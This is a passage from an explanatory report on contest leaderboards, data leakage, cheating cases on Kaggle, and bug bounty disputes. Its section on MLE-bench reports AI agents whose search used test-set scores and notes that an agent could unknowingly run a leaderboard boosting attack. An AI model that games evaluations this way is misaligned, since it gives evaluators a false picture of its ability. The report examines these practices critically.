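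Blum and Hardt tested this version in two ways. Against a boosting attack adapted to the Ladder, it kept the bias within the range expected from chance. They also used it to rescore 1,785 real submissions from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, and the rankings hardly changed, with a few teams near the top swapping places. Those swaps mean little, and the order near the top may be mostly luck. When they used the private data to compare the public leader with the nine submissions below it, only two differed significantly from it after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

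Hardt later found a weakness in the Ladder. In many contests, a contestant can answer some of the questions with near certainty. An attacker can answer these wrong at first, then correct a few with each submission. Every submission then looks like an improvement, so the organizer keeps publishing scores, and the attacker can use those scores to learn about the harder questions.

Hardt's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to both the comparison and the published score. This reduces the error bound from about *n*^(−1/3) to about *n*^(−0.4), so halving the bound takes 5.7 times as much data instead of eight. Hardt also proved that no method can beat the older rate if its published scores always stay close to the real ones. In the simulations in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, noise three times as large as the chance variation in a random file's score mostly neutralized the attack. With 4,000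 labels, that noise is about 2.4 percentage points, which could easily hide the differences between the leading teams. The remedy is much more practical with a million labels, because the noise is then only 0.15 points.

### What happened in 120 contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) checked whether Kaggle's public scores were badly inflated. It compared the public and private scores Kaggle had released for 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy.

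They began by plotting the public accuracy of every submission against its private accuracy. If contestants were only learning the quirks of the public labels, public scores would keep rising while private scores leveled off. In all but one of the 34 contests, the two rose together almost one for one. The largest contest had more than 35,000 submissions and showed no sign of overfitting.

Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison for the top 10% of submissions, because overfitting might affect only the leaders, who have usually adapted most to the public labels. Public and private scores agreed closely in two of the four largest contests. The other two showed gaps of about one percentage point, but the public scores were too high in only one of them, a contest to predict which insurance policies customers would buy. They were too low in the other, a speech recognition contest.

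In their strictest analysis, they calculated the probability, for each submission, that a random division of the test set would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict in most of the big contests. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, the pattern adaptive overfitting would produce.

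This is the best evidence in the study that some overfitting occurred, but it gives little indication of how much. The insurance contest had almost 200,000 test examples, enough to make even a tiny gap statistically significant. The calculation also treats submissions as independent, although many contestants use the same software and make the same mistakes. Overall, Roelofs and colleagues found that the effects were typically less than 1% accuracy.

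Five contests had much larger gaps, and all of them had unusual test data. In a contest about identifying floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, the organizers confirmed that the public and private parts were not random samples of the same data. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Most of the contests with large gaps were classroom exercises, where organizers may take less care than in contests with prize money.

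The study covers only one way a score can mislead a sponsor. Because the public and private labels usually come from the same data, a model can do equally well on both and still fail on next year's patients. Roelofs and colleagues think that changes in the data may be a more pressing problem than repeated scoring.

### Why both results can be right

Roelofs and colleagues studied how thousands of contestants actually behaved, whereas the boosting attack shows what a determined person could do. Most contestants had no reason to attack the public leaderboard, because the private one decided the prizes. They trained models on real data and used the public score as a check.

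Choosing the best of many entries also inflates a score much less than voting does. With the 700 random files from the earlier example, a contestant who picks the file with the highest public score gets about 52.5%, compared with 63% from the vote. The vote scores higher because it combines information from every score, while picking uses only one file. Picking usually inflates scores even less in real contests, because a team's models make many of the same mistakes and chance therefore tends to move their scores in the same direction.

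Blum and Hardt offer a related explanation for why ordinary scoring works well in practice. If contestants use the public score only to see whether a new model clearly beats their previous best, they are effectively running the Ladder on themselves. This explanation depends on habits that the rules do not enforce.

Large test sets also helped limit overfitting. The contest with 35,000 submissions had almost 250,000 public labels, so a team that made 450 submissions using only the boosting attack would have reached only about 51% accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

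### When agents run the experiments

AI agents weaken some of these protections. A person who writes and runs each experiment will try perhaps a few dozen ideas, usually with some reason for each. An agent can try hundreds, including ones a person would consider too unlikely or too tedious. In March 2026, the winner of a Kaggle contest used AI agents that ran 850 experiments.

However, contestants can run an experiment without making a submission. At five submissions a day, scoring 850 experiments on the public leaderboard would take 170 days, so contestants test most of their ideas on labeled data they already have, training a model on one part and checking it on another. Kaggle cannot limit how often they do this. If 850 equally good models are each 80% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will score about 82% on 4,000 labels by luck. An agent that picks that model has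 overfitted to its own test data before submitting anything.

The private leaderboard protects the sponsor against this, since luck on the contestant's own data does not carry over to hidden labels. The win in March is therefore some evidence that running hundreds of experiments can produce real improvements. But it is only one contest, and the study by Roelofs and colleagues dates from 2019, before agents could do this work.

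An agent could also carry out the boosting attack unintentionally, without it or its owner knowing that it was an attack. Kaggle contestants commonly average the predictions of several models, and some use public scores to decide which models to include. An agent told to raise the public score might do the same with hundreds of weak models, and the result would be close to Blum and Hardt's majority vote. The daily limit and the private labels would still protect against this, but only if the organizer controls the scoring.

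### The dispute over MLE-bench

OpenAI's *MLE-Bench*, the best-known benchmark for AI agents that compete in Kaggle contests, relies on entrants to keep the correct answers away from their own agents. It consists of 75 old contests, and an agent's score is the percentage in which it would have won a medal. Kaggle does not publish the private labels, so OpenAI's software divides each contest's public training data into new training and test sets. Entrants run this software on their own computers, grade their agent's work and send OpenAI the reports, so they have the answers the whole time.

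A dispute over repeated scoring began in February 2026 with *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026), which reported a score of 62.66% for an agent called LoongFlow. The agent makes many versions of a solution and builds on the better ones. Another user, AtrixTang, pointed out that the published code graded each version against the test answers and used the result to guide the search. AtrixTang compared this to training on the test set and wanted such entries on a separate leaderboard. A third user noted that nobody can tell whether entrants who don't publish their code do the same.

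Joe Needham, one of the maintainers, replied that entrants did not have to provide source code or full details of their method, but that the leaderboard showed whether the code was available. The maintainers accepted the entry. They also added a column for known leakage, which, according to OpenAI's note, marks entries whose entrants report that their agent uses leaked test labels. OpenAI marked LoongFlow and the top entry, Disarray, which had scored 77.78%. The maintainers later moved both to a separate table.

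In March, a critic who had gone through the published code and papers argued in issue 138 on the benchmark's GitHub page that this was unfair, because at least two other agents still on the main leaderboard also used test results. One was Famou-Agent, whose three entries included the new leader at 64.44%. According to the critic, its published code added a bonus for each medal to the test score and used the total to decide which versions of a solution to develop further. The other, from a company called Leeroo, graded every attempt and stopped as soon as one won a medal, as Leeroo had disclosed in its paper.

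Letting an agent try until it earns its first medal can greatly raise its chance of getting one, even though it never sees a detailed score. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of reaching the medal threshold by luck, an agent that can try ten times has an 89% chance of a medal.

The Famou-Agent team had said that its agent used feedback only from separate validation data. The critic replied that the team had since emptied its code repository and published nothing to support the statement. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, a discussion of a rival entry, BenMyoung said that the leading entry linked to the first version of Famou-Agent, although the team had submitted the second. If so, the code shows that the team once built a search guided by test scores, but not that the leading entry used one.

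By the critic's count, only 15 of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard had enough published code for outsiders to check them fully. Eight were partly published, and five had nothing published. The critic's main complaint was that the maintainers had moved entrants who admitted using test scores off the main leaderboard but assumed that those who disclosed nothing had followed the rules, which gave teams an incentive to publish as little as possible.

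The critic's complaint about incentives holds up even if the critic is wrong about Famou-Agent, because a penalty that depends on confession mostly discourages people from confessing. The critic's proposed remedy is weaker. Returning to one leaderboard, with columns for hardware, outside information and use of test scores, would remove the penalty for honesty, but readers would still depend on what each team chose to report. It would also rank agents that had used the answers in their search alongside agents that had not, which was AtrixTang's original objection.

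The argument over BenMyoung's entry shows how hard it is to check even a cooperative team. BenMyoung's company, Dalpha, said that its agent never received test scores, and published some of the agent's code when other users asked for evidence. One user then noticed that the agent checked the format of its files with OpenAI's full grading command, which calculates the score and the medal thresholds. OpenAI provides a separate tool that reports only whether a file is valid. BenMyoung answered that Dalpha's software discarded the score before the agent could see it, and that the agent used the command from a few to more than 20 times per run. This may well be true, but outsiders could not confirm it because part of the software that handled the command's output was private.

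The same users also asked about one contest in which Dalpha's agent had scored at least 0.855, while no other agent had passed 0.836. The published code shared six design features with the solution that won the original Kaggle contest in 2022. The user who found them did not allege cheating, since a language model could have learned the winning solution from public web pages during its training. Keeping the test labels secret does not prevent this. An agent could follow every rule and still win a medal by using a solution that a person found years earlier, and that medal would tell a sponsor little about how the agent would do on a new problem.

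The maintainers paused new submissions on April 24, 2026, and BenMyoung said that Dalpha would update its entry once they published new criteria. In May, warlockee (2026) submitted an entry anyway, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, to put the result on record. It includes a formal declaration that the agent received no signals from the test set. A declaration like this makes the rule clear, so a team that breaks it can't blame vague instructions. But OpenAI would still have to trust the team, unless it ran the agents itself or kept the answers on its own computers, as Kaggle does.

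## Leaked labels, forbidden data and disqualified winners on Kaggle

### Clues that exist only in the contest files

Even when Kaggle withholds the labels, the data it releases can accidentally reveal them. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return, and its staff number the records of returning patients first and everyone else's afterward. A model can then learn that a low number means a return. It will score well without learning anything medical, but it will be useless for next year's patients, whose numbers follow a different order. Timestamps can also reveal the labels if staff edited the returning patients' records later than the others, and so can file names that include the ward's initials.

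Data scientists call this problem leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defined it as the introduction of information about the thing to be predicted "that should not be legitimately available to mine from." What counts as legitimate depends on how the sponsor will use the model. DataRobot, a machine learning company, gives the example of a lender predicting which loan applicants will default. A note that a collections agency contacted the borrower predicts default almost perfectly, but the lender won't have that note when the application arrives. The same note would be fine in a model that estimates how much the agency will recover.

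The private leaderboard does not protect against leakage. A random split puts the same clue in both parts of the test set, which inflates the public and private scores equally. Comparing the two scores, as Roelofs and colleagues did in their study of 120 contests, would not reveal the leak.

Kaufman and colleagues discuss the INFORMS 2010 Data Mining Challenge, a Kaggle contest to predict the movements of an unnamed stock over the next hour. About 30 teams scored above 0.9, and the best scored above 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. These scores were possible because the test files included the prices of related stocks from after the moment of prediction, which contestants could use to work out what the unnamed stock had done. Investors don't have those later prices when deciding whether to trade, so the models were useless to them. The organizers made a separate ranking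 for entries that used no future information, but they couldn't verify which entries belonged in it.

Organizers still make simpler mistakes. In November 2024, a contestant called da_ reached a perfect score in a contest on Zindi, a platform similar to Kaggle. Six days before the deadline, da_ explained how in the post *Data Leakage in Test set* (2024). The organizers had numbered the test rows in sequence without shuffling them, so da_ could tell which of two classes each row belonged to by splitting each location's rows at the right point.

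Using a leak is usually gaming, not cheating, because the organizer gave everyone the files that contain it. A contestant who reports a leak gives up an advantage that might have won the competition. Once a few teams use it, the others have to do the same or fall behind. Packt's *Handling leakage*, a section of a handbook for Kaggle contestants, notes that some people call leaked clues "golden features," although a model that relies on them is of little or no use to the sponsor. The organizer can fix the problem by replacing the test data, but only if someone reports the leak early enough.

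### The PetFinder contest

In another contest, a winning team added the answers itself. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, wanted to learn what makes an animal's online profile appealing, so it asked Kaggle contestants to predict how quickly each animal would be adopted. In April 2019, it congratulated the winners, who had beaten about 2,000 teams, and said it would work with them to use their solutions (PetFinder.my, 2019). The first prize of $10,000 went to Bestpetting, a team of three.

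Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian high school student who had finished sixth, volunteered to help build the winning solutions into the website. Nine months after the contest, he discovered that Bestpetting's code contained answers to the test questions. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team had probably scraped them from PetFinder.my or Kaggle. The team had encoded them in what DataRobot describes as an apparently random identifier for each row of data. The code decoded them through layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process." It used the real answer for only one pet in ten, to avoid a suspiciously good score.

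Minixhofer calculated that the entry would have scored about 0.43 without the stolen answers and ranked about 100th. Vice gives the winning score as 0.912, but this is hard to reconcile with the method it describes. The contest used a measure called quadratic weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the predictions}}{\text{squared error expected by chance}}$$

A score of 0.43 means that the errors were 57% as large as those chance would produce. Correcting a random tenth of the answers removes about a tenth of the errors, which reduces that figure to 51% and raises the score to only about 0.48 or 0.49. In a contest where 0.43 was good enough for 100th place, that gain could easily have decided who won.

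Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, a member who held Kaggle's highest rank, Grandmaster. The evidence suggested that Pleskov was the main person responsible. Pleskov also lost a job at H2O.ai, a software company that had made the hire after the contest. In an apology on Twitter, Pleskov promised to return the prize money and blamed the desire to be ranked first on Kaggle. The rankings therefore gave Pleskov a reason to cheat beyond the $10,000, but they also gave Kaggle something valuable to take away. Bestpetting might not have been caught if the sponsor had never tried to use the model.

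### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook, now Meta, offered $1 million in prizes for software that could recognize deepfakes, videos altered or generated by AI. Kaggle hosted the contest, which ended in March 2020. Facebook then tested the programs on 10,000 videos the contestants had never seen, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). A team called All Faces Are Real led the preliminary standings. Facebook announced the winners in June, after removing the top two entries because of the outside data they used. The first prize of $500,000 went to Selim Seferbekov, an engineer in Belarus, according to Fortune (2020).

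The rules allowed outside data if it was "available to use by all participants of the competition" without charge and teams posted access to it on the contest's forum before the entry deadline. According to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020), the team All Faces Are Real had used Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of portraits, and faces it had taken from YouTube videos with a CC BY license. That license lets anyone reuse a work, even commercially, if they credit its creator.

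According to the team, Facebook and Kaggle agreed that it had met both conditions but said it had broken separate rules on documenting winning submissions. Facebook thought some of the data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights" and asked the team for permission from the people shown. The team had no such permission and could not identify them. It said it had not knowingly tried to get around any rule, and asked why Kaggle had never explained that outside data also had to meet the stricter requirements for winners.

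Facebook's concern was reasonable, because a CC BY license covers the copyright in a video but does not show that the people in it consented. Facebook had made its own training videos with more than 3,500 paid actors who had consented, and it required Seferbekov to publish the winning algorithm. Publishing a face-analysis model trained on people who may not have consented could have caused Facebook legal trouble.

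But contestants had asked about the outside data rules during the contest. Seferbekov, who later won, asked on the forum how the organizers would check that teams had followed them. He also asked about YouTube videos and got no answer for three months. Facebook's rules required teams to post their outside data before the deadline, so it could have prevented the dispute by checking the posted datasets and telling everyone which ones to avoid, without investigating all 2,114 participants.

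The team All Faces Are Real had little prospect of compensation, because the rules limited any damages to a contestant's actual expenses, up to $10. Facebook's final list ranks the team seventh, probably for another of its entries. Kaggle users called this a "semi-disqualification," and several took the team's side.

Bestpetting and All Faces Are Real both lost first place after a review, but only Bestpetting had cheated. It stole answers and hid them, and its model was much worse than its score suggested. All Faces Are Real trained on public data, and its model did well on videos outside its training data. Its dispute was an honest one, yet it lost a prize 50 times as large as the one Bestpetting took by fraud. A harsher penalty might discourage cheating, but it would not have helped All Faces Are Real understand the rule.

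### Running the code on hidden data

Kaggle now runs many of its contests as code competitions. Contestants submit a program instead of a file of predictions, and Kaggle runs it on its own computers. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains that contestants see only a few sample test records, which Kaggle replaces with the real test set after they submit. Organizers can also limit running time, internet access and outside data, according to a copy of Kaggle's documentation on Hugging Face.

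These contests prevent people from studying the test records and labeling them by hand, which Kaggle's rules forbid but organizers would otherwise find hard to detect. They also make it harder to extract labels from scores, as Whitehill did. Cutting off the internet stops a program from looking up answers while it runs. The limits on computing also keep teams from blending hundreds of models, as the Netflix Prize winners did, into something that needs too much computing to be practical.

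Hiding the test set does not remove a leak, though. If record numbers predict the answer, a program can use them as easily as a person can. Contestants can also still bring the answers with them. The PetFinder contest was already a code competition, so Bestpetting had to hide its answers inside its submission.

A sponsor can stop contestants from getting the answers in advance by testing models on events that have not happened yet. In 2021, the trading firm Optiver offered $100,000 for models that predict how much stock prices will fluctuate over ten minutes. According to HeroX's *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction*, which reproduces the contest's rules, Optiver scored the models on market data from the three months after contestants had finished training. But winners have to wait for their money, and for some questions the wait would be years.

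### Checking the winners

The Optiver rules also require winners to do several things before they receive a prize. They must deliver their code and documentation, describe the computing resources needed, and show that the code can reproduce the winning submission. This catches people who labeled the test set by hand or altered their predictions after running the model. It would not have caught Bestpetting, because the team's code would have reproduced the winning score perfectly. Catching Bestpetting required someone to read the code and ask what "get_dict" was for.

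Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make all winning solutions public so that rivals could look for tricks. Winners often had to put their code under an open-source license, but the rules did not require them to publish it. Minixhofer said even sponsors misunderstood this difference. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, a 2026 contest on another platform, comes close to Minixhofer's proposal. The organizers run the submitted code on data they have never released and review the top entries by hand. The top ten teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking, and rivals have a strong incentive to read it. Sponsors who want exclusive rights, however, would not accept a publication requirement.

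Reading the code will probably become harder as AI writes more of it. AI agents generated more than 600,000 lines in the contest they helped win in March 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding*. Most of this was presumably for experiments left out of the final entry. But Minixhofer had trouble following a few disguised functions written by people, and a reviewer with thousands of unfamiliar lines to read could easily miss something similar.

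### Rules for outside data and AI assistants

The Optiver rules settle the question that All Faces Are Real had raised. Outside data must still be public and free to every contestant, but permission to use it now "does not limit your other obligations," including those of winners. Winners must confirm that they have the right to license their submission to the sponsor. If the sponsor finds a problem, it can disqualify the entry or give the contestant a week to fix it. A week may be enough to replace software that has the wrong license. Removing training data is harder, because the contestant has to retrain the model, and the new model may not reproduce the winning predictions.

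The outside-data clause in the Optiver rules does not require contestants to post their data on the forum before the deadline. This saves effort, but rivals and the sponsor lose a chance to object while a team can still change its model. Meta chose a different remedy for its later Video Similarity Challenge. The host, DrivenData, told contestants that the top performers would have to certify in writing that they had permission to use all their outside data, and might have to document it. A team that had read this rule would at least have known to ask whether it needed permission from the people in its videos.

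Rules on AI assistants mostly address cost and privacy. Optiver allowed automated machine learning tools if contestants had suitable licenses. Kaggle's more recent standard rules also cover language models, and allow a tool only if it is reasonably accessible to everyone at minimal cost. A small subscription is acceptable, but a data license that costs more than the prize is not. PokeAgent's *Official Competition Rules*, for a 2025 contest outside Kaggle, has a similar "Reasonableness Standard." Contestants are expected to use coding agents under the 2026 *Code of Conduct & Rules* of ML Marathon, a University of Wisconsin contest series that runs on Kaggle. DrivenData was stricter in a 2026 contest on recognizing children's speech, and barred contestants from using assistants such as ChatGPT to handle the data if the assistant would retain it.

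None of these rules would stop an assistant from putting test answers into a contestant's program. The 2026 rules of CAR-bench, a contest for AI agents, come closer by allowing lookup tables prepared in advance only if they do not encode answers to the test set. This forbids Bestpetting's trick whether a person or an AI wrote the code, although the organizers still have to find the table.

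## Bug bounties: disputes over scope, severity and duplicates

In bug bounties, researchers and the organizations that pay them often disagree about what a security flaw is worth, because no software can calculate it. Kaggle contestants, by contrast, usually agree on the score and argue about how someone got it.

### From report to payment

Suppose a researcher finds that anyone who reviews a product in an online shop can hide code in the review that runs in the browser of every customer who opens the page. The researcher reports the flaw to the shop's bug bounty program. The shop must then decide whether the flaw is real, in scope and new, how severe it is, and how much to pay.

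The software company GitLab describes its procedure in *HackerOne Process*. HackerOne validates each report first. GitLab's staff then review that check and set aside reports that are out of scope, repeat an earlier report or describe an intended feature. They calculate a severity score for the rest before any bounty is awarded. A platform may do much of the early work, but the sponsor usually has the final say on every question, so it decides whether it has to pay and how much.

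| Question | Error that helps the sponsor | Error that helps the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Calling a flaw intended behavior | Presenting harmless behavior as a flaw |
| Is it in scope? | Reading an exclusion too broadly | Stretching the scope to cover an excluded system |
| Is it new? | Treating two similar flaws as one | Reporting one flaw as several |
| How severe is it? | Assuming an attack would be difficult | Assuming the worst case |
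| How much is it worth? | Paying the bottom of the range | Demanding the maximum |

Sponsors have good reasons to be skeptical of reports. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one company's response to the volume. But a sponsor that wrongly rejects a report keeps both the money and the information. InnoCentive's early contracts made sponsors give up the ideas they rejected. That rule would make no sense here, because the shop's customers need the fix whether or not the researcher gets paid. The sponsor's main reason to judge reports fairly is the risk that researchers will stop reporting flaws to it.

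### Whether a flaw counts

In February 2026, a pseudonymous researcher called MrBruh reported a flaw in the chipmaker AMD's update software that an attacker could exploit by intercepting a computer's internet traffic. According to MrBruh's *The RCE that AMD wouldn’t fix*, AMD's program closed the report the same day because its terms excluded such attacks. After MrBruh's blog post about the flaw attracted attention, AMD reconsidered the report and asked MrBruh to take the post down until it had a fix. AMD agreed to repair the flaw and credit MrBruh but refused to pay, saying the flaw affected optional tools and relied on intercepted traffic. MrBruh estimates that the reward would have been about $10,000.

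In its security bulletin, AMD (2026) thanked MrBruh and gave the flaw a severity score of 7.7 out of 10. AMD had published the scope exclusion in advance, so it was entitled to refuse payment. But the exclusion poorly reflected what AMD needed, since the company later released fixes for three products. TechSpot's *AMD changes rules, denies researcher $10,000 bounty* (2026) reports that AMD later reworded its rules to forbid researchers from publishing even out-of-scope flaws without its consent. Researchers who find such flaws must therefore stay quiet without the payment that usually compensates them for doing so.

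Unclear scope can also stop people from reporting flaws. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 bug hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, and two said they might not report a possible flaw because they wanted to avoid an argument over scope.

A sponsor's staff sometimes disagree about whether a flaw is real. Justin O'Leary reported one in a Google Cloud tool in March 2026. A Google engineer replied "Nice catch!" and told him to set up a payment, according to HackingPassion. Eleven days later, Google's reward panel ruled that the tool was working as intended. O'Leary (2026), in *ConfigConfusion*, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and maintains that Google does not dispute what the tool allows an attacker to do. The engineer and the panel may have answered different questions, since an engineer can want to change a dangerous design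 that a reward panel considers the customer's responsibility to configure safely. The reversal is still hard to defend, because Google had already told O'Leary to expect money and reportedly kept its internal case open at the highest priority.

### The first-reporter rule

Most programs pay only the first person to report a flaw. If they paid everyone, a researcher could report a flaw, tell five friends about it and share six rewards. But the rule also leaves honest work unpaid. If a shop takes four months to fix a flaw in its review page, everyone else who finds it during that time gets nothing, and the delay doesn't add to the shop's bounty costs.

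Paying only the first person to report a flaw also encourages haste. Suppose there is a 5% chance each day that a rival will report the same flaw. A researcher who spends another week investigating has a 30% chance of losing the whole reward, so the extra work is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by at least 43%. Sponsors may therefore receive hurried reports that leave out how far the damage could spread. Google counters this by adjusting rewards for report quality (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*).

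Outsiders can't check a sponsor's ruling that a report is a duplicate, because the earlier report is usually confidential. The security researchers known as Mysk reported a macOS flaw to Apple in October 2025. *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) quotes their account, in which Apple told them five months later that it had fixed the flaw and was treating their report as a duplicate. Mysk doubted this, because the flaw had existed in all earlier versions of macOS and had seemed new to Apple's security staff. Two people can find an old flaw at about the same time, so the ruling may be correct. If it is, Apple may have known about the flaw before October and left it open until March. Mysk has stopped reporting flaws through Apple's program.

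A sponsor can make a duplicate ruling more believable by adding the later researcher to the original report. Four people told Akgul and colleagues that this reassured them the sponsor was not lying, even when they received no money. However, sharing the report also shows one researcher's work to another and may reveal details the sponsor wants to keep private.

### The HackerOne employee who resold reports

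In 2022, a HackerOne employee used this confidentiality to sell other people's findings. The employee started work on April 4 with access to researchers' reports, then contacted sponsors under the name "rzlr" about flaws that others had already reported. The scheme came to light on June 22, according to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain*, which quotes the company's incident report. A sponsor told HackerOne that it had received a report resembling an earlier one, and gave detailed reasons for doubting that this was a coincidence.

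HackerOne found from its logs that only one employee had opened all the reports in question. It also found that the employee had used a fake account to collect rewards for a handful of them, and payment companies confirmed that the money had gone to a bank account linked to the employee. HackerOne cut off the employee's access within 24 hours of the tip and fired them a week later. It found that the employee had contacted seven sponsors.

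Two days before the firing, the owner of a Twitter account under the name rzlr accused HackerOne of banning them over "baseless claims" and ignoring requests for evidence. The Stack, which found the account, thought the post was probably about the same case but could not confirm it. The duplicate check stopped at least one payment. The software company Sage told The Stack that rzlr had approached it directly in May. Sage sent rzlr to HackerOne, where the report matched an older one, so Sage paid nothing.

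HackerOne said the original researchers' rewards were not affected. Afterward, it planned better logging, more staff to watch for insider threats, stricter screening of new employees and tighter separation of data.

Some researchers had suspected for years that HackerOne's staff were stealing reports. Cimpanu (2022), in *HackerOne discloses malicious insider incident, and nobody's surprised*, describes complaints that staff would dismiss a report as harmless, and that other sponsors would then reject the same finding as a duplicate. Nobody produced proof, and there is an innocent explanation for the duplicates, because many companies have the same common flaws and many people look for them. The 2022 case showed that such theft was possible, but it did not confirm the earlier complaints.

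### One flaw with two severity scores

If the shop accepts that the report is new, it has to judge how severe the flaw is. Many sponsors use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. An evaluator answers eight questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much private data the attack exposes. CVSS assigns a number to each answer and uses a formula to combine the numbers into the score.

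In the shop's case, suppose the attacker can work over the internet, needs no account, and can read and change a small amount of data in customers' browsers. The evaluator also has to decide whether the attack requires "user interaction." A customer must open the page, which suggests that it does. But the attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into opening it, because customers read reviews anyway, and this suggests that it does not. With the other answers fixed, the formula in CVSS version 3.1 reduces to

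$$\text{score} = 1.08\,(2.73 + 4.57u)$$

where 2.73 reflects the damage, 4.57 reflects how easy the attack is in other respects, and *u* is 0.85 if no interaction is necessary and 0.62 if it is. CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, so the flaw scores 7.2 without interaction and 6.1 with it. The first score is "High" and the second is "Medium."

According to The Block, Immunefi, a bug bounty platform for crypto projects, had paid $7.45 million for 559 high-severity reports and $3.34 million for 723 medium-severity ones, an average of about $13,300 and $4,600 each. Immunefi uses its own severity scale, and the averages cover different flaws, but a sponsor with similar rates would save about $8,700 if it decided that opening a page counts as interaction and so rated a report medium instead of high.

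*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that 30% had never read the documentation. Asked about a flaw in Google Chrome, around 70% answered that the attack came over the network, which matches CVSS's official examples, while the rest thought it was local. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Evaluators can therefore be inconsistent even when they have no money at stake.

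A flaw can also allow more than one attack. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers could exploit in a difficult way or an easy way, with different effects. The organization that scored it chose the attack with the greater impact, but other evaluators might combine the easier method with the worse damage and produce a score that fits neither attack.

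### From severity to a dollar amount

Severity often determines only the maximum reward. Some crypto programs also publish a formula for calculating the amount. One program on Immunefi pays 10% of the funds directly affected by a critical flaw, with a minimum of $10,000 and a maximum of $50,000. If a flaw endangers $300,000, the researcher should receive $30,000. The program measures the funds at the time of the report, so the sponsor can't reduce the reward by moving money afterward. The formula leaves much less to dispute, though the two sides can still disagree about which funds were "directly affected."

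Without a payout formula, the advertised maximum can give researchers unrealistic expectations. Protos' *Whitehat hacker accuses Injective of ghosting after $500M bug disclosure* reports that the researcher al_f4lc0n found a flaw in Injective, a crypto network, and estimated that it put $500 million at risk. The researcher said Injective fixed the flaw, went silent for three months and then offered $50,000. According to MEXC, Injective's maximum for a critical flaw was $500,000.

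This is the researcher's account, and Injective may have thought that less money was at risk or that an attack was less likely to work. Immunefi puts its median payment for a critical flaw at $20,000, so the offer was not unusually low for the platform. But if the estimate of $500 million was even roughly right, it is hard to see what kind of flaw would have earned the maximum.

### Mediators, arbitrators and outside judges

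A researcher who disagrees with a ruling can ask the platform to mediate, but platforms generally cannot overrule the sponsor. In interviews by Akgul and colleagues, eight people viewed mediation negatively and five viewed it positively. Supporters found it useful for explaining technical points to a sponsor's staff. Four interviewees thought platforms favored the companies that pay them.

The platform can also become a party to the dispute. Cointelegraph's *Immunefi suspends TrustSec amid bug bounty dispute* describes how the firm Trust Security reported what it considered a critical flaw in a crypto project. The project called the report out of scope, and the firm publicly accused the platform, Immunefi, of unjustly denying it a reward. Immunefi then suspended the firm for 90 days. Such penalties may discourage false accusations, but they also discourage justified ones.

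Immunefi now also offers arbitration by an outside body. Tech.eu's *The bug-bounty court bringing order to DeFi* (2025) explains that the platform tries mediation first. If that fails, either side can take the case to the London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation, whose arbitrators examine the report, the evidence and the program's rules. Their decision is legally binding, but arbitration is available only if the sponsor has enabled it, and the sponsors most likely to reject valid reports have the least reason to enable it. The best evidence on whether arbitration helps would be how often arbitrators overturn a sponsor's ruling.

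Code4rena and Sherlock, which run contests to find flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and move crypto funds), avoid part of the problem. The sponsor puts up a prize pool for a contest lasting days or weeks. Judges who do not work for the sponsor decide which findings are valid and how severe they are, and Sherlock lets contestants challenge the first decision. When the pool is fixed, the sponsor saves nothing by rejecting a finding because the money goes to other contestants, but this gives contestants a reason to argue against each other's findings.

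These contests also pay for duplicates. Under a formula that Code4rena has used, each of the *n* people who find the same high-severity flaw receives

$$\frac{10 \times 0.9^{\,n-1}}{n}$$

shares of the pool. A sole finder gets 10 shares, while two finders get 4.5 each and five get about 1.3 each. Reporting an hour earlier makes no difference, so contestants can use the whole contest to investigate. This works because everyone reports by the same deadline. In an ongoing bounty, the sponsor would have to delay payment until it was sure that nobody else would report the flaw.

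Escrow addresses the risk that a sponsor will agree to pay and then not do it. Immunefi has offered vaults for bounty money, according to Decrypt's *Security Platform Immunefi Launches Smart Contract Bug Bounty Vaults*. A deposit can show that the sponsor has the money, but it won't settle a dispute over severity unless someone other than the sponsor can release the funds.

### Protection from lawsuits

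Looking for flaws in someone else's systems can be illegal, so many programs include a safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Sixteen of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed thought working without one was risky, and six would not consider it. Five did not find a safe harbor essential, some because they thought the law already protected them or that legal threats were rare.

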